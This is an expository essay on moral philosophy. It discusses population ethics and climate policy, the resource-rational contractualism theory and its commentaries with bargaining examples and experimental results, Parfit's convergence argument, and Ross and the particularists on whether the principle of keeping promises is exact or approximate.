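Broome and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) have worried that governments can't choose a climate policy sensibly until they know how to value changes in population. Arrhenius and colleagues give two reasons to think that governments can choose sensibly without knowing this.

The simpler reason is that rival axiologies may favour the same policy. Suppose that both total and average welfare rise with every cut in emissions, all the way to 100%. The two views may differ on how much worse a 90% cut would be, but the full cut is best on both. Arrhenius and colleagues think a programme to improve the education and status of young women in developing countries could be a realistic example. The women and those around them would live better. Some would choose to have fewer children, which is a loss on the total view if the additional children would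 have had good lives. But slower climate change might allow more good lives later on. If so, both total and average welfare would rise, and nobody would need to decide which of them matters in order to support the programme.

This depends on the facts and will not always work. A politician may have to decide whether to settle for a 95% cut in return for better health care, and then it matters how much worse 95% is than 100%. Arrhenius and colleagues also mention wild animals as an exception. Natural selection may keep the average welfare of a species within a narrow range while its numbers rise and fall, so the total and average views could imply very different policies.

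Their other reason is that the theorems allow populations of any size, while real populations have limits. They suggest generous limits, such as 10⁵⁸, an estimate of how many simulated human lives a superintelligence could create with the energy in the universe. They prove that an axiology can satisfy the usual conditions when these are restricted to populations below such a limit. On their account, the intuitions behind the total view and those against the repugnant conclusion may seem to clash only because philosophers extend them to populations that no policy could produce.

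The limit removes less of the problem than it seems to. The repugnant conclusion is a claim about *any* population of excellent lives, so it is false if the largest possible population can't be outnumbered. But suppose a life barely worth living has a welfare level of 1 and an excellent life has a level of 100. Someone who applies the total view below a limit of 10⁵⁸ lives will still rank 2 trillion lives barely worth living above 10 billion excellent ones. They will also prefer some population of barely worthwhile lives to any population of fewer than 10⁵⁶ excellent ones. People who found the original comparison repugnant were not usually thinking of populations larger than that.

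A lower limit would exclude more of these comparisons, and a limit of a trillion people would be high enough for most decisions a government faces. This is a good reason not to delay climate policy until philosophers agree. But it doesn't show that their disagreement is confused, just as recommending similar carbon prices didn't show that economists and philosophers agreed about pure time preference.

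### Which condition to give up

Some arguments about population do mix practical advice with moral standards. Someone who says people should have fewer children and give them better lives may be thinking of crowded schools and scarce water. A total utilitarian can accept that advice if smaller families now make humanity more likely to survive, and neither of them has to take a position on Z to agree on it.

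Suppose that A and Z are two complete histories of the world. Both last equally long, nobody in either has treated anyone unjustly, and nobody has to choose between them, so there is no advice to give. The total utilitarian still thinks that Z is better, the average utilitarian thinks that A is, and both have read the proof. Neither can persuade the other by pointing out that the other's view implies something most people find absurd, because every view that ranks all these populations consistently does. They have to argue about which absurdity is easier to believe. Knutsson disagrees with both of them on a separate question, whether a million flourishing strangers can make up for two people in torment.

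## Which ideal do everyday moral rules approximate?

People wait their turn, leave their neighbours' property alone and split bills evenly, usually without asking why. Even if all these rules are heuristics, we still need to know what they approximate, because that determines when someone should break them. Hare and Kulveit thought they approximate the choices of a perfect consequentialist. A group of cognitive scientists thinks they approximate the agreement that the people affected would reach if they could negotiate.

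*Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) sets out this theory, and the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on it in June 2026. The theory's ideal comes from contractualism, the family of views on which right acts follow principles that people would agree to under suitable conditions. A resource-rational person gets the best results they can from limited time, information and mental effort.

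### A negotiation nobody has time for

Levine and colleagues take morality to be a way of settling competing interests among people who want different things but whose success depends on what others do. Ideally, everyone affected would meet and agree on what to do in the case at hand. This is usually impractical, so people save effort in two ways. They agree on standards they can reuse, and they work out what others would accept instead of asking them. The table combines the two, mostly with Levine and colleagues' own examples.

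| What the agreement covers | Ask the people affected | Imagine what they would say | Reuse an earlier agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| This case only | Two friends settle how to share a taxi fare | A hungry worker considers whether her colleague would mind her taking a granola bar | A student whose lateness went unpunished once expects the same next time |
| How much each person's interests count | A health agency debates who should get scarce treatment | A man considers whether his friend would feel undervalued if he refused a favour | Parents who count their children's wishes equally cut a fancy cake to suit all three |
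| Which acts are allowed | Fishermen agree on limits to protect their fishery | A driver in a traffic jam asks what would happen if everyone used the hard shoulder | A swimmer assumes that the rules at a new pool are the same as at her old one |

The middle row resembles consequentialism. Once people have agreed how much each person's interests count, they can choose whatever does the most good by those weights. But the weights may be unequal, and they depend on people's roles. A kindergarten teacher puts his pupils first at work and his elderly parents first when he visits them. The bottom row resembles deontology, because people can follow its rules without thinking about consequences. In Greene's dual-process theory, counting lives and refusing to push are products of competing systems, whereas in the contractualist theory both kinds of thinking are shortcuts to the same agreement.

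A useful rule has to be general enough to apply often and specific enough to be right most of the time. A rule against stealing from one particular woman in one café on one date would never be wrong, but it would almost never apply. The rule "Don't do anything!" applies everywhere, but it is wrong whenever someone ought to act.

The theory also predicts that people will stop relying on a rule and think harder when a situation is unusual, because old agreements may not fit it, or when the stakes are high, because mistakes do more harm. They may also reopen a question when they expect to gain from it. If two colleagues want the same empty office, the one who would lose under a seniority rule has a motive to suggest talking it over.

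### Dividing ten tokens

An agreement that suits everyone involved may not produce the most good overall. Levine and colleagues show this with two people dividing ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. The sums are small, so we can treat a dollar as the same amount of welfare for both. We can also suppose that neither gets anything if they fail to agree.

Economists often predict the outcome with the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It selects the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, each measured against having no deal. If the first person gets *x* tokens, the gains are *x* and 2(10 - *x*), and their product is largest when *x* is 5.

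| Tokens (first, second) | First person gets | Second person gets | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10 | $0 | $20 | $20 | 0 |
| 3, 7 | $3 | $14 | $17 | 42 |
| 5, 5 | $5 | $10 | $15 | 50 |
| 7, 3 | $7 | $6 | $13 | 42 |
| 10, 0 | $10 | $0 | $10 | 0 |

A utilitarian would choose the first division, which produces $20, but the first person has no reason to agree to it. Bargainers would choose five tokens each, although this produces only $15. Someone who wanted both people to end up with nearly equal amounts of money would give the first person seven tokens.

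Levine and colleagues think that five each is probably closest to most people's idea of a fair split. This is weak evidence that people are approximating a bargain, because "half each" is also the simplest rule. Bargaining and equal shares can give different splits if we change what happens when the talks fail. If the second person can get $8 elsewhere by walking away, their gain from a deal is 2(10 - *x*) - 8, and the product of the gains is largest when *x* is 3. The first person's share falls from five tokens to three only because the other person needs the deal less. A rule of equal shares would still give each of them five, and a utilitarian would still give the second person all ten.

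If the two people can also pay each other, bargainers do best by giving all ten tokens to the second person, who then pays the first $10. Each ends up with $10, for the $20 total that the utilitarian wanted. So when people can compensate one another, the rival ideals often imply the same use of resources, which makes it hard to tell from ordinary behaviour which ideal people have in mind.

### Paint, patients and high stakes

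The best evidence for bargaining comes from cases in which someone breaks a rule and compensates the person affected. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) asked participants about someone who could earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour was out of reach. A model of "virtual bargaining" fitted participants' judgements better than models based on following rules or adding up welfare. In virtual bargaining, people imagine what the absent person would agree to, so painting the house is acceptable if the neighbour gets a large enough share of the money. Adding up welfare would not explain why the neighbour's share mattered, since the money does some good whoever keeps it.

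Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, tested the prediction about stakes with 200 participants, 50 in each of four groups. Two groups read about an urgent care doctor with ten patients in line. The first patient was never the most seriously ill, so the rule of first come, first served conflicted with treating the patient in most need. The symptoms ranged from low to medium severity in one group and from medium to high in the other. The gap in severity between the first patient and the sickest was the same in both.

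The other two groups read about a stranger who offers Hank money to paint ten neighbours' front doors blue. The offer was $50,000 for one group and $5 million for the other. Split among the neighbours, even the smaller sum would give each $5,000, well above the average that people in earlier research had asked for having a door painted. Participants rated how acceptable it was to follow the rule and to break it, from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable).

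| Average rating | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor treats the first person in line | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Doctor treats someone else first | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Hank turns the stranger away | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Hank accepts the offer | 4.4 | 5.3 |

All four ratings moved in the predicted direction, though the fall in the rating for turning the stranger away was only just statistically significant. In the doctor's case, higher stakes reversed the order of the ratings. In Hank's case, participants found it more acceptable to leave the doors alone even with $5 million on offer.

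Averages can't show whether everyone shifted a little or a few people shifted a lot. *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* (Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared models of how participants judged a case they could handle either by virtual bargaining or by a standard rule. About a third of participants followed the rule when the stakes were low and switched to bargaining when they were high. Another third seemed to follow the rule whatever the stakes, and the rest always seemed to bargain. A model in which people bargained more when the stakes were lower did not fit the data.

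So the theory's central prediction describes about a third of the participants. Those who always followed the rule may have been saving effort, or they may have thought it wrong to interfere without permission, whatever the owner would have said. In the second case, they would not be using a shortcut. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), one of the commentaries, likewise argues that computing capacity alone does not determine which moral process people use.

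The researchers in these studies inferred effort from people's answers, but the answers could have other explanations. Making a gravely ill patient wait usually does more harm than making a mildly ill one wait, even if the difference in severity is the same. Someone who weighed the consequences equally carefully in both versions might therefore give different answers. Answers about Hank might also differ without a difference in effort, since a person who always bargains can be surer that all ten neighbours would accept $500,000 than that they would accept $5,000.

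Imagined bargains can also be biased towards the person imagining them, a problem that Levine and colleagues say little about. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, draw on research showing that negotiators overestimate how fair their own position is and how far others will agree with it. If two people each imagine that a fair bargain would give them six of the ten tokens, each will feel cheated by five. High stakes may be a reason to think harder, but they also make self-serving errors more damaging. As with Owen's lies, a simple rule could then do better than case-by-case judgement, even at matching the agreement people would really reach.

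Mullen and Bauman add that people often accept an outcome they would otherwise reject if the procedure behind it was fair. Hank's neighbour might have agreed to a blue door for $5,000 but still resent finding it already painted and a cheque on the mat, because even a correct guess about her answer left her without a say in the decision.

### A consequentialist version

In *What is Morality for?*, the commentators Lieder, Cheung and Maier accept that moral rules may be efficient approximations but question the choice of ideal. They point out that people with limited resources can also approximate the ideals of other moral theories. One of their candidates is global consequentialism, which assesses everything by its consequences, including rules, motives and ways of thinking. Another is that people pursue several moral objectives at once.

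The experiments show how strong this objection is. In the doctor's case, the alternative to following the rule was weighing consequences, which took more effort but involved no bargaining. The result therefore supports the claim that people save effort, but it doesn't show whether the effort they save is that of working out an agreement. A consequentialist can explain the queue as a rule that prevents arguments but is worth breaking when someone might die.

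The case of Hank's doors seems to favour contractualism more, but a consequentialist can explain it too. Only the neighbour knows how much she would hate a blue door. If Hank has to pay her enough that she would agree, he has good evidence that painting the door does more good than harm. If he only has to judge that the total benefit is large enough, he will probably underrate her loss. A rule requiring compensation could therefore be a heuristic for doing the most good.

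Levine and colleagues reply that bargaining explains strict property rules in general better than maximising welfare does. People strongly object to taking something from a person who hardly uses it and giving it to a person who needs it, even though this would often increase welfare. But consequentialists have long defended property rules as protection against bad guesses about who needs what, and against the fear and conflict that confiscation causes. This objection becomes better evidence for contractualism only when people know that none of these effects will follow, and Shou and colleagues found that people seldom fully believe such stipulations.

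To tell the ideals apart, we need cases where the likely agreement differs from the outcome with the most welfare and everyone knows the figures, as in the token example. The evidence from such cases is mixed. Levine and colleagues cite experiments in which people who divided resources together came close to the Nash solution and considered the result fair. Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked people whether two "rational" outcomes of this general kind were moral. Over 80% called the outcome immoral in one scenario, and a plurality did in the other. This counts against treating whatever rational bargainers would accept as people's moral ideal. It doesn't show that people would rather maximise total welfare, since they may dislike both options.

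Disagreement about new rules is also hard to interpret. Levine and colleagues use the Covid-19 pandemic to illustrate how people renegotiate rules. Broad rules such as "isolate completely" came first, followed by exceptions for small groups of friends, walking outdoors without a mask, and taking a sip of water on a plane. Fu and Mei, in *Moral flexibility without mutual benefits*, reply that moral change during the pandemic led to persistent disagreement, which they attribute to social identity, confirmation bias and emotion. But the disagreement alone does not show whether people share an ideal and reason badly or reason well towards different ideals.

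### Those who cannot bargain

Most people think it is wrong to torment a stray dog, although the dog has nothing to offer them and can't take part in any agreement. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that Levine and colleagues understate how many ordinary judgements are hard for their theory to explain, including those about animals and future people. He also thinks they overstate how many are hard for deontological and consequentialist theories to explain.

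Future people, like the dog, cannot bargain with us. Someone born in 2126 cannot offer anything in return for lower emissions today, or threaten to refuse a deal. If an agreement includes only the people who can bargain now, it will protect later generations only as far as present people care about them. A utilitarian, by contrast, adds later people's welfare to the total.

Levine and colleagues had already accepted some limits of this kind. They exclude parents' sense of duty to their children, which they think evolved without any reasoning about agreement, since infants have so little bargaining power. They also exclude condemnation of victimless acts, and admiration for virtues such as courage when no one else benefits. They suggest two explanations for concern about distant strangers. People may extend a standard beyond the cases it was made for, as when a shopkeeper treats a tourist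 with the courtesy that keeps regular customers coming back. Or they may treat the powerless well because it makes them look like good partners to everyone else.

Both explanations could be extended to the dog, and both may be true of how people came to care about animals. But on the first, kindness to animals looks like a rule of thumb applied too widely. A utilitarian who accepts the same history can say that people are finally extending their concern as far as they should, since the dog's pain matters as much as anyone's. Because the history is the same on both views, we can't judge whether the concern is a mistake without first choosing an ideal.

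*Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026) replies to the commentaries, sorting their points into possible extensions, challenges and wider applications, and uses them to revise the theory and clarify its limits. Narrowing the theory is a reasonable answer for psychologists, who can explain much of moral thinking without explaining all of it. But it also concedes something to Lieder and colleagues, because if everyday rules approximate an agreement in some areas and something else in others, no single ideal underlies them all.

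### What people would agree to and what is right

The theory of Levine and colleagues is descriptive in Baron's sense because it is about how people judge. It uses an ideal to explain what moral thinking does, as a biologist might explain what kidneys do. Even if every rule people follow were a shortcut to a bargain, that would not show that bargains make acts right.

A worker may accept a very low wage and terrible conditions because there is no better option. Both worker and employer are better off with the deal than without it, and the Nash solution predicts that the employer will take most of the benefit, just as the second person got more tokens by having $8 elsewhere. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that many people find such a deal wrong, but treat this mainly as a reaction that their theory may not cover. A moral philosopher can't set the reaction aside so easily, because it may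 be evidence that an agreement between unequal parties is the wrong ideal.

Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, think the theory treats two traditions as one. In the contractarian tradition, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes, self-interested people make the deal that serves each of them best. The other tradition is contractualism, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* uses in a narrower sense for the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that an act is wrong if it violates principles nobody could reasonably reject. The worker has good reason to accept the job, but may also have good reason to reject a principle that lets employers profit from desperation. A deal can therefore be acceptable under the contractarian ideal but wrong under Scanlon's.

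What people would agree to also depends on what they know, as the footbridge case shows. The man on the bridge would refuse to let anyone push him, so six people who already knew their positions would not all agree to a rule that permits it. But suppose the six had to choose a rule before learning who would be on the bridge and who would be on the track. A rule of pushing would give each a five in six chance of surviving, compared with one in six without it, so people who cared only about their own survival would choose to push. John Rawls called this kind of ignorance a "veil", and Levine and colleagues leave its role in ordinary thinking to future research. Asking what everyone would agree to therefore can't settle the footbridge case until we specify whether they agree before or after learning their positions, and consequentialists and deontologists will disagree about which it should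 be.

Some of the same researchers propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) that AI systems should use these shortcuts to an ideal agreement when making moral decisions. Evidence that people think this way is relevant to the proposal, but the proposal also needs a moral argument.

### Parfit's mountain

Levine and colleagues call their work a "triple theory" after an argument by Derek Parfit, who did mean to say what makes acts wrong. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit compared rival moral theorists to climbers on different sides of the same mountain, because he thought the best versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism and consequentialism would converge. The main part of his argument, somewhat simplified, is as follows.

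1. Everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everybody to accept. This is Parfit's revision of Kant's Formula of Universal Law.
2. There are some principles that would make things go best if everybody accepted them.
3. Everyone has strong impartial reasons to choose those principles, and nobody has personal reasons that decisively outweigh them.
4. So everyone could rationally choose those principles.
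5. There are no significantly worse principles that everyone could rationally choose.
6. So everyone ought to follow the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best.

Parfit started from Kantian ideas and arrived at a form of rule consequentialism. He also argued that nobody could reasonably reject its principles, which is Scanlon's test for moral principles.

The argument depends most on its third step. Suppose a rescuer can save either one stranded person or five others. Parfit thought that the one could rationally choose a principle of saving the five, although she would die. She could also rationally choose to be saved. The argument requires only that it is not irrational for her to choose the outcome that is better overall, even if it means her death.

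Levine and colleagues' bargainers would not choose this way, because they look for a deal that leaves each of them better off. So the two triple theories can give different answers about the tokens. If the best outcome is the one with the most welfare, Parfit's argument implies that the first person could rationally choose a principle that leaves them with nothing, which a bargainer would refuse. If fairness also makes outcomes better, Parfit's principles might favour a more equal split, but then the argument depends on a view about fairness that utilitarians reject.

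Parfit's conclusion also leaves out act consequentialists. They deny the first premise because they think that what everyone could choose for everybody to accept does not settle what one person should do when others behave differently. Many Kantians will object that Parfit changed Kant's formula before showing that it leads to consequentialism. Scanlon himself has become less confident in his contractualism. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), he still finds it appealing that people should be able to justify their actions to others, but says he may well have been mistaken to develop a specific moral theory from this idea.

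The legal philosopher Liam Murphy accepts that these theorists are working toward the same moral theory, but he thinks it is the wrong one. They all treat morality as a kind of imaginary lawmaking, in which we look for the principles that would be best for people in general to follow. Real legislators can judge a law by its effects because enforcement ensures that most people comply. Moral theorists have no reason to assume any particular level of compliance, and Murphy thinks that the effects a principle would have if people accepted it are morally irrelevant when they don't accept it.

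The disarmament example supports Murphy up to a point, since disarming was the worse choice for a country whose rival kept its weapons. Defenders of Parfit can reply that the best principles would include instructions for dealing with people who don't follow them. The example of the Frenchman with the warm room is harder for Murphy to explain. The man's neighbours are actually following the heating rule, and many people still think he is wrong to break it. Murphy could agree only if he found a reason other than the good effects of everyone accepting the rule, such as unfairness to the neighbours.

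Parfit thinks rival moral theorists are all looking for the ideal standard and have failed to notice how similar their best answers are. If he is right, much of their disagreement about principles comes from this oversight, not from confusing rules of thumb with ideal standards. But people who accepted the same principles could still disagree about why those principles are binding. One might say that breaking them makes things go worse, and another that it treats people in a way they could reasonably reject.

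### Who has a claim to the tokens

A utilitarian and a contractualist can both teach children to share equally and ask before they borrow. They can agree that people judge their own bargaining position badly, and that a doctor should sometimes take patients out of turn. If both treat queuing as only a rule of thumb, they may never find a case where they disagree about who should go first.

The theories do give different answers in the token case. Suppose the two people will never meet again, cannot pay each other, and know exactly what each token is worth. The utilitarian gives all ten to the second person, because each token does that person twice as much good. A contractarian says the first person has no reason to accept this, and Scanlon's followers may say the first person could reasonably reject a principle that always ignores whoever benefits less. These views differ on whether someone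 has a claim to a share that would do more good for someone else.

If the tokens were ten pieces of food, and the second person were a hungry stray dog that would benefit twice as much from each piece as the first person, the utilitarian would give the same answer. The contractarian would have to explain what, if anything, the person owes the dog, since a dog can't bargain.

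## Are moral principles exact or approximate? The case of a promise

A promise gives one person a claim to something that might do more good for someone else. Most people think we should keep our promises but should sometimes break them, so "keep your promises" can't be the whole truth. It might be a rough version of an exact principle, a true principle with limits, or a summary of how people feel. Which it is depends on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true.

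### A thousand units of good, or a thousand and one

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) imagines that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A. Another act would produce 1,001 units for B, who has received no promise. The two acts' other consequences are equally good. An act consequentialist has to say that benefiting B is right. Ross thinks most people would disagree, and that only a much bigger difference could justify breaking the promise.

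Utilitarians usually reply that the other consequences are never equal, because a broken promise weakens the trust that people need to make agreements. Ross responds that, however much trust matters, some benefit to B would make breaking the promise better by just one unit. Suppose keeping the promise does 20 units of good by strengthening trust, and breaking it does 30 units of harm. Keeping it is then worth 1,000 + 20 = 1,020. If the benefit to B is 1,051 instead of 1,001, breaking it is worth 1,051 - 30 = 1,021, so the utilitarian must recommend breaking it. Ross also imagines two men dying alone together. If one has made the other a promise, keeping it can't affect anyone's trust in promises later, but Ross thinks the duty remains.

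Ross reports that he tried to give up his conviction about promises and couldn't. This doesn't help us choose between him and Hare, who would expect a well brought-up person to feel bound by a promise even when keeping it does no good. A rule consequentialist could keep the promise too, if the best rules forbid breaking promises for small gains.

### A duty that always counts

Ross explains the case by distinguishing a person's actual duty from what he calls prima facie duties. An act is a prima facie duty if it has a feature, such as keeping a promise, that would make it an actual duty if nothing else morally important were involved. His list also includes making up for wrongs, returning favours, distributing happiness justly, helping others, improving oneself and not harming people. When these duties conflict, the actual duty is whichever is most pressing.

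Ross compares the duty to keep a promise to gravity. A rising balloon is still subject to gravity, although other forces determine which way it moves. In the same way, a promise still counts when another duty outweighs it. Someone who misses an appointment with a friend to help the victims of an accident does the right thing, but should feel some compunction and make it up to the friend.

For Ross, "keep promises" is exact if it means that a promise is always a reason to keep it, and approximate only as a guide to what a person should finally do. He thinks mature people can see that the general principles are true, much as they can see that mathematical axioms are. But they can't be certain which duty is stronger in a particular case, and he offers no formula for weighing them. He compares weighing duties to judging a poem, whose overall beauty nobody can calculate from its separate merits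 and faults. People therefore get closer to the right answer by studying the case more carefully, not by making the principle more precise.

Suppose Owen, who judges acts by the good and harm they do, would help B, while Ruth agrees with Ross. If Ross is right about what moral claims are, Owen and Ruth disagree about a matter of fact, and at least one of them is mistaken.

### Principles as reminders

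Jonathan Dancy, the best-known moral particularist, denies that a promise must always count as a reason to keep it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains that, for particularists, a reason for acting in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against. If something looks red, that is usually a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Particularists see no reason to expect moral reasons to be more regular. For example, wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that doesn't count in favour of doing it.

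One particularist counterexample to Ross is a person who promises not to keep their next three promises. If this person then promises to return a book, the fact that returning it would keep a promise may be a reason not to return it. Ross could reply that the two promises simply conflict, and that each still counts. A promise made under threat is a harder case for him, because many people think it gives no reason at all. His defenders can add "unless made under threat" to the principle, but particularists answer that there may be no end to such additions. They also point out that the absence of a threat only allows the promise to be a reason to return the book, and isn't itself a reason to return it.

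According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Dancy has treated generalisations like "keep promises" as useful heuristics. On this reading, the rule reminds people that promises have often mattered and may matter again. It is a rule of thumb, and the ideal standard behind it is the right verdict in each case rather than a more accurate rule. A person reaches that verdict by noticing everything that matters in the case. People get better at this through experience, just as they learn the many uses of the word "and" without learning a definition that covers them all.

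A particularist can agree with either Owen or Ruth about A and B. Two people who rely on different reminders disagree only if they judge the same promise differently.

*Turning on Default Reasons* describes a problem for this view. If any feature can be a reason in the right circumstances, there seems to be no deep difference between pain and the colour of someone's shoelaces. Some particularists reply that pain counts by default, so we need a special explanation only when it doesn't. The paper argues that most versions of this reply are either implausible or too weak to solve the problem. The same problem arises for promises, which most people think matter more reliably than shoelaces.

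### Principles with exceptions built in

Another response to exceptions is to include them in the principle. In *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, Väyrynen starts from the idea that if a promise is a reason to act, something makes it one. He calls whatever does so the promise's normative basis. Under a hedged principle, roughly, a promise is a reason to do what one promised, provided its normative basis is present. If the basis is absent, the case is a permissible exception, and the principle is still true.

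People can accept the same hedged principle and disagree about its basis. Suppose Owen thinks promises matter because keeping them sustains trust, while Ruth thinks they matter because the other person acquires a right. In the case of the two dying men, keeping the promise would not sustain trust, so on Owen's view the promise gives no reason to act. On Ruth's view it still does, because the right remains. The hedged principle may be exactly true, but neither of them can apply it until they specify its basis. "Keep promises" is short for the full principle, and a better version would identify the exceptions correctly.

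Väyrynen also considers whether there are two kinds of promise. One might bind people because it is irrational to drop a voluntary commitment for no good reason, and the other because the promisee has a right. The sentence "promises ought to be kept" would then express two principles. Two people arguing about it might only be talking about different kinds of promise, which would make their dispute verbal in Chalmers's sense.

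Mark Lance and Margaret Little propose principles that hold in privileged conditions. Lying is wrong in such conditions, for example, but a game in which everyone expects to be deceived falls outside them. Peter Levine illustrates the idea with fish eggs, which turn into fish unless something intervenes, even though very few survive that long. A principle of this kind could be true even if most actual cases were exceptions, whereas a rule of thumb that usually failed would be useless. Tsu (2009) objects in *How the Ceteris Paribus Principles of Morality Lie* that principles understood in this way can't plausibly be called true.

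In an emergency, it may make little difference whether we weigh duties as Ross does or build exceptions into principles. Someone who can help accident victims should miss an appointment with a friend, either because the duty to help outweighs the promise or because the accident is an exception to it. Knoks's formal models of both approaches suggest that they are closer than they seem. The approaches may still differ over whether the friend deserves anything to make up for the missed appointment. Neither approach settles whether one extra unit for B is enough to cancel or outweigh the promise in Ross's case, which is what Owen and Ruth disagree about.

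### Why people say "always"

If moral principles have exceptions, it is odd that people so often state them without any. Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, offer an explanation from the psychology of language. "Lions have manes" is true although lionesses have none, but "all lions have manes" is false. In experiments, adults accepted false "all" claims of this kind 51% of the time. They accepted claims that are true of most but not all of the animals, such as "all tigers have stripes", 78% of the time. Ignorance can't fully explain this, because on 19% of trials people accepted an "all" claim just after correctly saying that only one sex has the feature.

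Lerner and Leslie think people accept the stricter claim because they judge the looser one to be true. They argue that the same happens with claims such as "lying is always wrong", though the experiments with lions and tigers didn't test moral claims. If they are right, many people who say "you must always keep your promises" believe only that promises are generally binding, and they may not disagree with someone who points out an exception.

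The explanation also casts some doubt on philosophers' own principles. Ross's claim that a promise always counts may seem self-evident only because promises generally count. Owen's claim that the act with the best consequences is always right may be attractive only because doing good is generally right.

### Approaching the moral truth

Moral realists think that there are moral truths and that people can know some of them. A realist may hope that our principles are getting closer to these truths, as physicists got closer to the truth about nature when they moved from Newton's laws to Einstein's. "Keep promises" might be an early approximation of an exact principle that nobody has stated yet, and "keep promises unless a life is at stake" might be a closer one. In *Principled Ethics*, Ridge and McKeever (2006) defend "generalism as a regulative ideal". A regulative ideal is a goal that can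 guide people's thinking even if they never reach it.

On this view, Owen and Ruth disagree as two physicists with rival laws do. Each can also regard the other's principle as an approximation to the truth. Owen will say that "keep promises" is only slightly wrong in Ross's case, because keeping the promise produces 1,000 units of good instead of 1,001. Ruth can say that "do the most good" is correct, as Ross thought, when nobody has made a promise or has any other special obligation, but that it goes wrong when somebody has.

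People who say that one moral principle is closer to the truth than another need a way to measure closeness. This is difficult even in science. In the 1960s, the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it keeps all the other's true consequences, adds no false ones, and improves on it in at least one respect. In 1974, Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently showed that, on this definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another. For example, if the supposedly better theory implies a truth that its rival doesn't, joining that truth to one of the better theory's errors with "and" produces a new falsehood that only the better theory implies, which Popper's definition doesn't allow. Philosophers have since proposed other measures but haven't agreed on one.

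The problem is worse in ethics, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, in truth, a promise counts for as much as 200 units of good. (Ross gives no such figure, and doubts that anyone could.) Over a lifetime, someone has 100 chances to do more good by breaking a promise. Breaking it would gain 5 units in 90 of these cases and 1,000 units in the other 10, so it is right to keep the 90 promises and break the 10. The table compares two principles that both get some of these cases wrong. The seriousness of a mistake is the difference in weight between the two considerations.

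| Measure of error | Always keep promises | Always do the most good | Closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of mistakes | 10 | 90 | Always keep promises |
| Total seriousness of mistakes | 8,000 | 17,550 | Always keep promises |
| Seriousness of the worst mistake | 800 | 195 | Always do the most good |
| Good lost through mistakes | 10,000 | 0 | Always do the most good |

Ruth can reject the last measure, since it gives no weight to broken promises. But even people who agree about the truth and all the facts may disagree about whether one serious mistake is worse than many small ones. That is partly a moral question, so closeness to the truth isn't a neutral way to settle moral questions.

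Sometimes we don't have to choose a measure. Einstein's theory predicts Mercury's orbit better than Newton's does and the other planets' orbits at least as well, so it has the smaller error on any sensible measure. If the 10 large gains in the example are lives saved, "keep promises unless a life is at stake" gets all 100 cases right and is better than both principles on the first three measures. But we can make this comparison only because the example stipulates which verdicts are correct, and if Owen chose them, "do the most good" would make no mistakes.

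Choosing a measure is easier for a rule of thumb than for a criterion of rightness, because we can look at the decisions people are likely to face and how much is at stake in each. A criterion of rightness has to cover every possible case, however strange, and there is no obvious way to count possible cases.

### Believing the verdicts without the theory

A theory could give every correct verdict and still be wrong about why those verdicts are correct. A consequentialist might count a broken promise as bad in itself, equal to a loss of 200 units. Breaking the promise to A would then be worth 1,001 - 200 = 801, and keeping it would be worth 1,000. This consequentialist agrees with Ross about A and B and, with suitable values for everything else, might agree with him in every case. But the consequentialist would say that keeping the promise is right because it has the best outcome, while Ross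 would say it is right because the promise created a duty to A.

In *A New Position in Metaethics*, Baumann considers what we should believe if the best moral theories agree about what to do but explain it differently. Baumann proposes constructive deonticism, which borrows from Bas van Fraassen's philosophy of science. Van Fraassen thinks a physicist can accept a theory about electrons while believing only what it implies about things people can observe. Electrons either exist or they don't, but different theories may fit all the observations equally well, so the physicist can remain agnostic about whether they do. Constructive deonticists similarly believe what a moral theory implies about which acts are right, but suspend judgement about what makes them right.

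Accepting a theory also means working with its concepts. In one of Baumann's examples, a human rights lawyer campaigns for a new right because that is the most effective way to meet an important need. The lawyer must believe the need is worth protecting but can be agnostic about whether human rights exist. Baumann also reports the philosopher Jussi Suikkanen's suggestion that consequentialism is more useful for thinking about climate change and contractualism for thinking about small broken promises. Using theories this way resembles treating them as models, except that constructive deonticists must believe the verdicts.

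On this view, "keep promises" approximates the complete set of correct verdicts, and a better principle matches more of them. A bad explanation doesn't make a principle a worse approximation. Ross and the consequentialist who subtracts 200 units disagree about the explanation, but neither can know who is right, and their disagreement never affects what they should do. Owen, however, disagrees with both of them about whom to help.

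Constructive deonticism is least useful in a dispute like Owen's, because it takes correct verdicts as its starting point. Baumann raises the related worry that people who stop believing moral principles may have less reason to believe their verdicts, since many people trust a verdict partly because a plausible principle supports it. Baumann thinks the best reply is that people can know which acts are right without any theory, but grants that someone still has to show this, and remains torn about whether to accept the view. The reply is convincing for torture but much less so for one extra unit of good, where thoughtful people give different verdicts.

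### If principles only describe what we want

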